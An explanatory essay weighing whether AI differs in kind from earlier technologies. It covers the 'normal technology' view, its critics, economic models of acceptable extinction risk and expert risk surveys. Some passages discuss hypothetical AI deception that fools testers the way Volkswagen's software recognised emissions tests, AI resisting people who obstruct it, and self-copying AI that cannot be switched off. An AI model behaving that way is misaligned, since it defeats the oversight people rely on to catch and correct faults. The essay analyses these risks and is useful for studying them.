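*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments against worrying about AI, including that AI systems will fail in minor ways first and that developers will learn from these failures. Another skeptic pointed out that nobody rushed to write rules for airplanes before working out how to make them fly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI is already in use and that nobody knows how future systems will fail. Airplanes are also an unusually favorable example because their crashes are easy to notice.

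Some earlier products did have hidden faults. Leaded gasoline and X-rays hurt people for years before most of them noticed, because the damage was slow. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent, because their software recognized an official emissions test and limited pollution only during it. Some computer viruses also stay inactive when they detect that someone is studying them. But programmers wrote these deceptions on purpose, whereas AI researchers worry that training could produce deception that nobody intended.

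Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an influential case against treating AI as an exception among technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call deception by AI systems an important but ordinary engineering problem. They argue that organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they expect its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

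This deals well with a clumsy system, but a deceptive one would avoid detection by fetching the paperclips without doing harm. Against such a system, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on inspecting its internals, using other AI to detect deception, and adding outside safeguards that don't depend on its honesty. The Volkswagen case gives them some support, since researchers caught the cheating by measuring emissions on the road, though only after the cars had been on sale for years.

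### Machines with aims of their own

Most machines do nothing until a person uses them, but many warnings about AI concern a system that would pursue a goal by itself and resist anyone who got in the way. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* retells one version, in which an AI makes the million paperclips it was asked for but can never be completely certain of the count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for checking. The article says that such stories now show significant weaknesses, because today's best systems seem much more human than the early theorists expected, but it does not conclude that these systems are safe.

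AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether a sharp line separates machines with goals from machines without them, and describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A system further along might tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so, much as most people want money but don't rob banks.

People have also lost control of machines before. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had intended, and it disrupted thousands of them. An engineered virus could also spread without an operator, but neither it nor Morris's program can work out what the people trying to stop it will do next. The worry about AI depends on a system that can plan as well as act, so comparing AI to a thermostat doesn't help much in judging that worry.

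Nielsen thinks how much power an AI system would confer matters more than whether it would go rogue. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage for a dictator or for a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone. He calls cheap, simple methods by which a small group could cause a catastrophe "recipes for ruin". He thinks people will probably discover one eventually if institutions stay as they are, and that AI far more capable than humans would make this happen sooner.

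This argument for caution does not depend on disputed claims about machines' goals, but it also makes AI look less exceptional. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the danger came from technological power itself, not from one especially destructive invention. AI would then be the latest and fastest case of an old problem, and the argument for more caution would rest on that pattern. Nielsen himself says that if superhuman AI were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem to later generations.

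### Many kinds of work at once

A power loom can weave cloth but can't keep accounts, so factory owners had to mechanize one task at a time. Many displaced workers or their children moved into jobs that needed more thought and less physical strength. If a single AI system can do most kinds of office work, many occupations could change at the same time, and people might not have another kind of work to move into.

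AI is a general technology, as electricity and computers were. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that it differs in what it automates, because it can process knowledge and even make decisions, as well as look things up. This would affect control as well as jobs, since earlier machines replaced workers but usually left a person in charge, and AI could replace that person too.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will shift to supervising AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. They also point out that jobs involve more than their most obvious task. Truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, guard the freight and handle paperwork, and most of that work is harder to automate than highway driving. As machines take over one task, people concentrate on others.

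However, supervising AI also takes judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if a person must approve every decision an AI makes, that person tends to approve them without proper review, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, automatic cut-offs, limits on what a system can access, and designs that make its actions reversible. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a critical post, notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could apparently leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and asks what would be normal about that.

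One answer is that institutions would still choose how much to delegate to AI. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize writers who treat advanced AI less as a technology than as a magic substance that dissolves human institutions. They are right that companies and courts won't vanish because a better program exists, but these institutions can still hand over most of their decisions to it.

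### AI that improves AI

If AI can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a group of forecasters that includes Scott Alexander, predicted that such a loop would begin within two to ten years and produce a profound jump in AI capabilities. Users and regulators who need a decade to adapt might then have much less time.

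Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and people have adapted to the results. But human engineers still did much of the work, and each generation of chips took a year or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress will stay gradual, because AI developers already rely heavily on AI and the share of automated work has been rising slowly. The AI Futures Project agrees that there need be no sudden break, but it forecasts continuous progress that it compares in steepness to the face of Mount Everest.

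Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that a better design cannot remove limits outside the system, such as the patients and time that drug trials need. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. This concession had become more prominent by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

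Narayanan's condition matters because AI already writes most of these companies' code. But writing code is only part of research, so the loop has not necessarily closed.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Some technologies can keep causing harm after people decide to stop using them. CFCs went on destroying ozone after governments agreed to cut production, and nobody can recall a published AI model or an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons either, so this problem is not unique to AI. But if an AI system could copy itself or had taken control of important institutions, even its developer might be unable to switch it off.

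Critics of cultural pessimism can answer that precautions are also hard to undo. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives an example of one that was undone and one that has lasted. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Terrorists' use of dynamite helped to expand government surveillance, which Americans have largely accepted. A bad rule can last for generations, as supporters of nuclear power know, but people can repeal it as long as they are alive and free to do so.

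### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which both transformed society. They mean that people should expect AI to change the world over decades and should treat it as a tool they can keep under control. They present this as the most plausible middle course, rather than a certainty, and they leave out military AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps that people often treat as one. The first is "invention", the development of new AI methods, such as the language models behind chatbots. The second is "innovation", the development of products that use those methods. A person or company then has to adopt the product, which may mean changing how they work. Finally, its use has to spread through society, sometimes after changes in the law. Most benefits and harms come only once people use the technology, so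 a breakthrough in a laboratory doesn't produce an equally sudden change outside it.

Electric power is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, factories gained little productivity from electricity. They benefited only when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

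Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals have reason to be careful, since one company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn by trial and error would have caused crashes.

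Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings power. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. On this basis they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since roughly caught up with professional forecasters, which is closer than many people expected but doesn't contradict the prediction.

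Narayanan and Kapoor's view leads to different advice about safety. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting its power. They would also put most defenses against misuse outside the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a thief. Email filters and secure browsers protect people without needing that information.

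They expect the usual mix of markets and regulation to punish carelessness. They note that Waymo, the most careful of the companies developing self-driving cars, became the most successful, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media went worse, because harm was much harder to trace to a particular product.

Nuclear power also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not to run reactors carelessly, because a reactor accident mostly hurt the country that had it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think reactors are the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. They add that public backlash badly limited what nuclear power could do, so on this point they agree with the critics of cultural pessimism. However, the comparison assumes that AI accidents will stay local. Fallout from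 Chernobyl crossed borders, and people who fear runaway AI deny that its accidents would be contained.

### Why others expect faster change

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. While hospitals spent years on sepsis software, individual doctors began using ChatGPT. In one study, 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. The group argues that AI's generality makes this possible, since anyone can consult a chatbot much as they would a junior colleague, without a committee's approval or new equipment.

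Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most such uses are safer than they sound. In an American Medical Association survey they cite in their guide, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. They are also unimpressed that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because trying a free chatbot is much easier than reorganizing one's work around it.

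AI's slow effect on the economy so far can't settle whether it differs in kind from earlier technologies. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, people who expect rapid change can say that a delay is normal even for technologies that later prove transformative, as electricity did. Both sides therefore predicted small early gains.

The disagreement is deeper about actors who can use AI without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it. AI companies can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works, and the AI Futures Project expects most of the danger to start there. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organizational change either. The argument from slow adoption is persuasive about hospitals, factories and law firms, where thousands of people have to change their habits, but it is weakest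 where a single laboratory or criminal could do serious harm.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs look normal so far, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because new abilities emerge that surprise even developers. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society has survived similar shocks. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and fixing it faster, rather than by restricting computers. Programs that find security flaws at a scale no human can match have been free for years, and defenders have benefited from them. This precedent is good evidence about computer attacks that people can repair, but weaker evidence about an engineered disease, because a software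 update can't protect a human body.

The groups also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit. The best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village, and methods have kept improving since psychologists began studying forecasting in the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never claimed a fixed biological limit, and that better tools would improve the people in the comparison too. This reply holds as long as people add something to what the tools can do alone. In chess, as they acknowledge, a human partner can now do little better than defer to the machine.

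The AI Futures Project thinks outside controls would fail if AI became much more capable than people. A good password protects you from an ordinary thief but not from a determined intelligence agency. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still have to worry that their own employees might be secretly working for the enemy. The group thinks people will likewise eventually have to make sure an AI system's aims are good. It agrees that controls would help in the early years and might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

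Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI doesn't necessarily resemble past technologies. It concludes that because AI is abnormal, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. People who agree that AI is an exception may therefore still disagree about whether to build it faster.

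### The printing press test

Opponents of earlier technologies also gave reasons why the technology they opposed was special. One way to test an argument against AI is to replace "AI" with "the printing press" and ask whether it would have been a reason to stop printing. If so, the argument probably proves too much, since hardly anyone now thinks Europe should have banned the press.

Many common arguments that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies fail because they also apply to printing. By 1500, about fifty years after Johannes Gutenberg began printing, more than 200 European towns had presses. Printing put scribes out of work and spread lies as well as knowledge, including those in a popular manual for hunting witches. Printed pamphlets helped fuel religious conflicts that ended in long wars. Nobody could foresee these results or recall a book once thousands of copies were in circulation.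 The arguments that AI will destroy jobs, spread falsehoods, help extremists or have unpredictable effects may be good reasons to regulate it or help the people it hurts, but they don't show that it differs in kind from printing.

Other arguments would not have applied to the printing press, which could not pretend to work properly, write its own pamphlets, design a better press or kill everyone. The differences that matter most to Yudkowsky and Soares therefore pass this test, provided that the two writers describe AI correctly.

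But while the test can show that an argument is too broad, it can't show that a narrower one is true. The exaggerated warning in 1935 that no lock could keep radio out of the home would have passed too, since parents could lock up a book.

Reassuring arguments should be tested in the same way, against a technology that did great harm, such as leaded gasoline. "People have always adapted" and "we will fix problems as they appear" would both have been reasons to allow it. So would the claim that the market punishes dangerous products, which was wrong in this case because drivers could not see what the lead was doing to children. Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific claim about self-driving cars is stronger, since a crash is easy to see and to blame on the manufacturer.

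Some people who worry about AI look for historical precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects past cases in which patterns like those feared from superintelligence caused serious harm. This is a sensible answer to anyone who calls the dangers science fiction, but the more precedents there are, the harder it is to claim that AI is different in kind.

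The argument that AI is an exception can still rest on the combination of proposed features, since no earlier technology had them all at once. Nuclear weapons threaten nearly everyone but don't choose their own targets. Pathogens spread by themselves but can't plan, and computer viruses can hide but have never threatened humanity's survival. Almost anything looks unique if the list of features is long enough, though, so the combination matters only if the features make one another worse. Some of them would, because a hidden fault is more dangerous in a system that can plan, and more dangerous still if nobody can switch the system off.

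### Novelty and scale

AI's novelty is by itself a weak argument for caution, though people often cite it. A lack of precedents removes grounds for both alarm and reassurance, so it should make people less certain of all their predictions, including pessimistic ones. AI might turn out to be more dangerous than anyone expects, or safer, or much more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this point to policy, saying that people don't know even the direction of some policies' effects, let alone the size. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make one more likely by concentrating power and leaving defenders without good tools. There is no reliable way to count the benefits that people would lose. This uncertainty should also trouble critics of cultural pessimism, who often claim to know that caution would do enormous harm.

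Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects that people should not act as if they were safe while they wait. It cites early March 2020, when some commentators thought the case for a Covid pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions to be a major worry. The asteroid example partly supports this objection, because astronomers kept tracking the asteroid while its path was uncertain. But they could do so without giving up anything valuable. Deciding what to do about AI is harder because waiting for evidence means either delaying its benefits or accepting more of its risk.

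The scale of AI's effects is a separate question from its novelty, since someone could think that AI works much like earlier technologies but will have a hundred times the effect. A larger effect would increase both the possible harm and the losses from unnecessary caution.

Scale alone doesn't favor either side. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of producing ten units of benefit and a 10% chance of causing fifty units of harm. On average it produces 9 units of benefit and 5 of harm, so it seems worth having. If the benefit and harm were both a hundred times larger, the averages would be 900 and 500, and the technology would still seem worth having. The answer can change if the harm is permanent, because people who lose an ordinary bet can recover and bet again. Deciding how much risk of permanent harm to accept requires a separate calculation.

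## Models of how much risk to accept from a technology

Scott Alexander tried to make that calculation in 2023, in his reply to Aaronson's comparison of AI's critics with antinuclear activists. He agrees with Aaronson about reactors, writing in Astral Codex Ten that building them at full speed might have led to one or two more Chernobyls but would have spared the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. He makes the same argument against housing rules and medical research review boards. He treats AI as an exception, mainly because of a betting rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956.

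### Why a gambler should not stake everything

Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet once a day on a coin flip. A win doubles her stake and a loss takes it. She is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time, so every dollar she stakes turns into $1.50 on average. If she stakes everything five days in a row, she will have an average of $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or about $7,594. That average comes entirely from the runs in which she wins all five flips and ends up with $32,000. The chance of such a run is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, and the other 76% of the time she ends up with nothing.

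Staking a dollar a day would be safe, but it would add only $2.50 in five days on average. Kelly worked out the best stake between these extremes. Let *p* be the chance of winning and *q* the chance of losing, and let her stake a fraction *f* of her money each time. A win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the logarithm of her money grows on each bet by an average of

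*p* log(1 + *f*) + *q* log(1 − *f*).

This is largest where its slope is zero, which means that *p*/(1 + *f*) = *q*/(1 − *f*). Since *p* and *q* add up to 1, *f* = *p* − *q*. With a 75% chance of winning, she should stake 75% − 25%, or half her money. Her most likely result after five bets is four wins and a loss, which leaves her with about $2,531. If she lost all five, she would still have about $31 to bet with.

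For Alexander, the exact stake matters less than the general lesson, which is never to bet everything at once, even on a very good bet. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide were bad bets, but society mostly recovered from them and could keep inventing. Developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, he expects a few deaths in freak accidents and abundance for everyone else. If they try ten things like AI at the same odds, their chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

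That frightening figure comes mostly from assuming even odds. If each of the ten gambles carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At a 1% risk it would be about 90%, and at 0.1% about 99%. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is one in a million can accept all of Alexander's reasoning and still see little reason to slow down. But small risks add up, and ten gambles at 1% are about as dangerous as one at 10%.

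### Objections to the casino

Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that the Kelly rule is not right for every gambler. It maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone who values each doubling of her money equally. A gambler who values every dollar equally should instead stake everything each time and accept the 76% chance of ruin. The rule is also meant for a long series of bets, in which people who follow it almost certainly end up richer than people who don't. That advantage doesn't apply if humanity will decide only once whether to build superintelligence.

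Logarithms also make the rule stricter than Alexander wants. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strict follower would refuse any chance of losing everything, however tiny. But Alexander says that the first vaccination carried a minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he thinks a world that never tried to build AI would be depressing. He can't use the rule to decide where to draw the line between vaccination and AI.

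Another reader thought the rule supports AI research, because developers can split one huge bet into many small ones. A chess program, an image generator and a chatbot were separate bets, and developers can raise the stakes as long as the results are good. This is sensible if each failure does limited harm and people notice it. It offers less protection against a system that hides its faults, because the early stages would look like wins.

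Refusing a technology also carries risk. One commenter wrote that if nuclear war has a 10% chance of destroying civilization this century, a one-in-a-million chance of a killer AI shouldn't influence anyone's decisions. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice as a trade between two risks, but notes that people who agree on this can still disagree about whether to speed up or stop. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives a rough test, based on the idea that superintelligent AI could reduce most other existential risks. Delaying it tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and less safe if it is low.

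The activists who fought nuclear power may also have thought the risk was very high. One reader pointed out that someone who sincerely believed nuclear power had a 50% chance of destroying the world could have used Alexander's argument to oppose it. The argument gives a reason to treat extinction separately from other risks, but no way to tell whose fear of extinction is justified.

How much risk people would accept is also a separate question from how much risk they think exists. Aaronson wrote that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. When readers took this as his forecast, he wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his forecast happened to be about 2% too, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play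 a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution."

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to derive an acceptable level of risk instead of picking one. He said in a 2023 talk that AI is "fundamentally different from nuclear technology" because its risk of extinction comes with incredible potential benefits, according to notes by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023).

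In his simplest model, people choose how many years, *T*, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀ exp(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−δ*T*). If *u*(*c*) is the well-being of a living person, and death counts as zero, people should choose *T* to make exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. Another year of AI puts δ × *u*(*c*) of well-being at risk. It adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. People should stop when the two are equal:

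*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Here *c*\* is the consumption at which they stop, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk. The expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the year is worth having. *v* rises as people get richer, and they should stop once it reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, which exceeds the gain, so they should never begin. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up."

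How soon people should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1% annual risk of extinction and γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

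The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and an average American has 6 units of well-being today, no amount of money can give them more than 7, so even infinite wealth tomorrow would justify at most a 1/7 risk of death. In a second model, with a one-off risk, Jones finds that the acceptable risk is half that, about 7.1%, because ordinary growth would provide part of the gain anyway.

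| Largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises growth to 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth, and death rates halve | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In Jones's model, halving death rates would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2 or 3, this changes the acceptable level of risk far more than infinite wealth does, because the limit on the value of money doesn't apply to extra years of life. The acceptable risk therefore depends most on how sharply γ limits the value of money and whether AI would help people live much longer.

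Economists can't answer the first question precisely enough to decide between going ahead and stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose model comes next, take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ. In Jones's equation, that value makes a risk of about 10% acceptable for fast growth alone, twice the risk that is acceptable when γ is 2. Estimates of γ that look close to an economist can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

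Jones and Kelly both use logarithms but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Under Kelly's rule, losing everything is infinitely bad. In Jones's model, each person loses the value of their remaining life in an extinction, which is large but finite, so a big enough gain can outweigh it. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people feel that extinction is much worse, and he admits that this view could lead to more conservative limits.

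Caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gives future years more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

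The poor have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and should accept the 2% annual risk that the average American refuses. But no country could take this risk only for itself, because extinction would kill people everywhere.

Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. His figures suggest this could be very valuable. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses for safety work. A coding error affected its original results on when to pause. The corrected results, from August 2025, show that pausing is worthwhile in some cases where the original results did not.

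### Whether faster growth is safer

In Jones's model, people are perfectly safe if they leave AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) drop this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* and distinguish two kinds of risk. People face a state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, every year they live with a certain level of technology. They face a transition risk when they develop something new, such as the risk that a laboratory experiment goes wrong.

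For state risk, speed helps. Let *A* be the level of technology and δ(*A*) the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level. The total risk over all time is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*,

and the chance that a catastrophe never happens is exp(−*X*). The speed of progress, d*A*/d*t*, is in the denominator, so people who pass through a dangerous range of technology faster face less risk in total. Suppose a stretch of history carries a risk of 0.2% a year (an invented figure). If it lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through, and if it lasts 25 years, about 95%. If progress stops halfway and the yearly risk stays the same, catastrophe is certain in the end.

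This is reassuring only if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to be, because as people get richer they value extra money less and their lives more, so they spend more on safety. In their model, if policy is good, the yearly risk rises and then falls, much as pollution has done in some countries as they grew rich. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever in the model only if γ is above 1. The diminishing value of money therefore makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner more hopeful about growth, although it makes Jones cautious about AI.

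The gain from faster progress may be small, though. In the paper's worked example, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A leap that brought technology forward by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of slightly more than 1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain. Many people who worry about AI think its risk is larger than that.

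Transition risk is therefore what matters most for AI, and the effect of speed on it is uncertain. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people do it, hurrying changes when a disaster happens but not how likely it is. If rushing makes each experiment riskier, for example because developers skip tests, faster progress can raise the total risk. Faster progress can also lower the total risk if good policy directs more spending to safety in response. Stopping altogether avoids transition risk but leaves people exposed to existing state risks.

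The two economists attach several warnings to their result, which concerns faster progress in everything at once. Speeding up dangerous technology but not the tools that protect against it can make catastrophe inevitable. Growth also helps partly because it leads people to regulate dangerous technology strictly sooner, so the paper doesn't support Andreessen's hostility to heavy AI regulation. Most of the good news depends on governments choosing sensible policies. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

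In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the broader claim that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they say this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, even if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. This counts against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that the world is now growing too slowly, since the safest rate could be above zero and still below today's.

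### Counting the people who die while waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make existential risk an academic subject, replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will probably die soon.

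He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could cure aging and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, and they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy whenever

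(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The long lives produce most of this result. If AI added only 20 years instead, the limit would fall to 33%.

The choice is usually about when to launch, though, and waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and people want the best chance of living to see a successful launch. Bostrom assumes that each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. If a year's work would cut the risk to 15%, waiting gives them about an 83% chance (97.5% × 85%), which is better than the 80% from launching now. If the work would cut the risk only to 19%, waiting gives them about 79%, and they should go ahead.

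In Bostrom's fuller models, people should usually launch a superintelligent system at once if the risk is low and wait less than ten years if it is higher. They should wait longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because they soon have what they need if it improves very fast and gain little by waiting if it hardly improves. Bostrom also suggests hurrying to build the system and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could learn most from testing it once it is ready.

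His assumption about death rates makes short delays look worse than they are. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. A 1-in-40 yearly risk would mean more than three times as many deaths. His assumption gives the right average lifespan, but it places many deaths in the next few years that would actually happen in old age. Using the actual death rate reverses the conclusion of the second example. Waiting a year to cut the risk from 20% to 19% gives people an 80.4% chance, compared with 80% if they don't wait, so they should wait.

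Waiting would also do less harm if doctors found another way to slow aging. Bostrom says that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay AI for 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is, although his results depend on it.

The most important assumption is that only people who are already alive count, so Bostrom's calculation treats extinction as the loss of the rest of their lives and nothing more. He notes that his earlier work showed even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count too. In an online reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the paper's support for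 faster AI development abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Interests differ even among living people. An 85-year-old with a failing heart has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy teenager. Bostrom says that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, favors launching sooner. The post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. A dying billionaire who owned an AI company might be an extreme example.

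Bostrom's argument resembles the complaint that critics of cultural pessimism make about nuclear power, but the 170,000 deaths a day he cites can be attributed to delay only if superintelligence would prevent them.

### What experts think the odds are

None of these models provides a way to measure how dangerous AI is. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew wide attention to AI researchers' discussions of a 10%, 20% or higher chance of catastrophe, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to determine it, and that some people use "doom" to mean only extinction while others include lesser disasters.

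In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely they considered human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The JLW Newsletter (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

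*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found much wider disagreement among its 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), put it at 0.12%. After long discussions, neither group had moved far toward the other.

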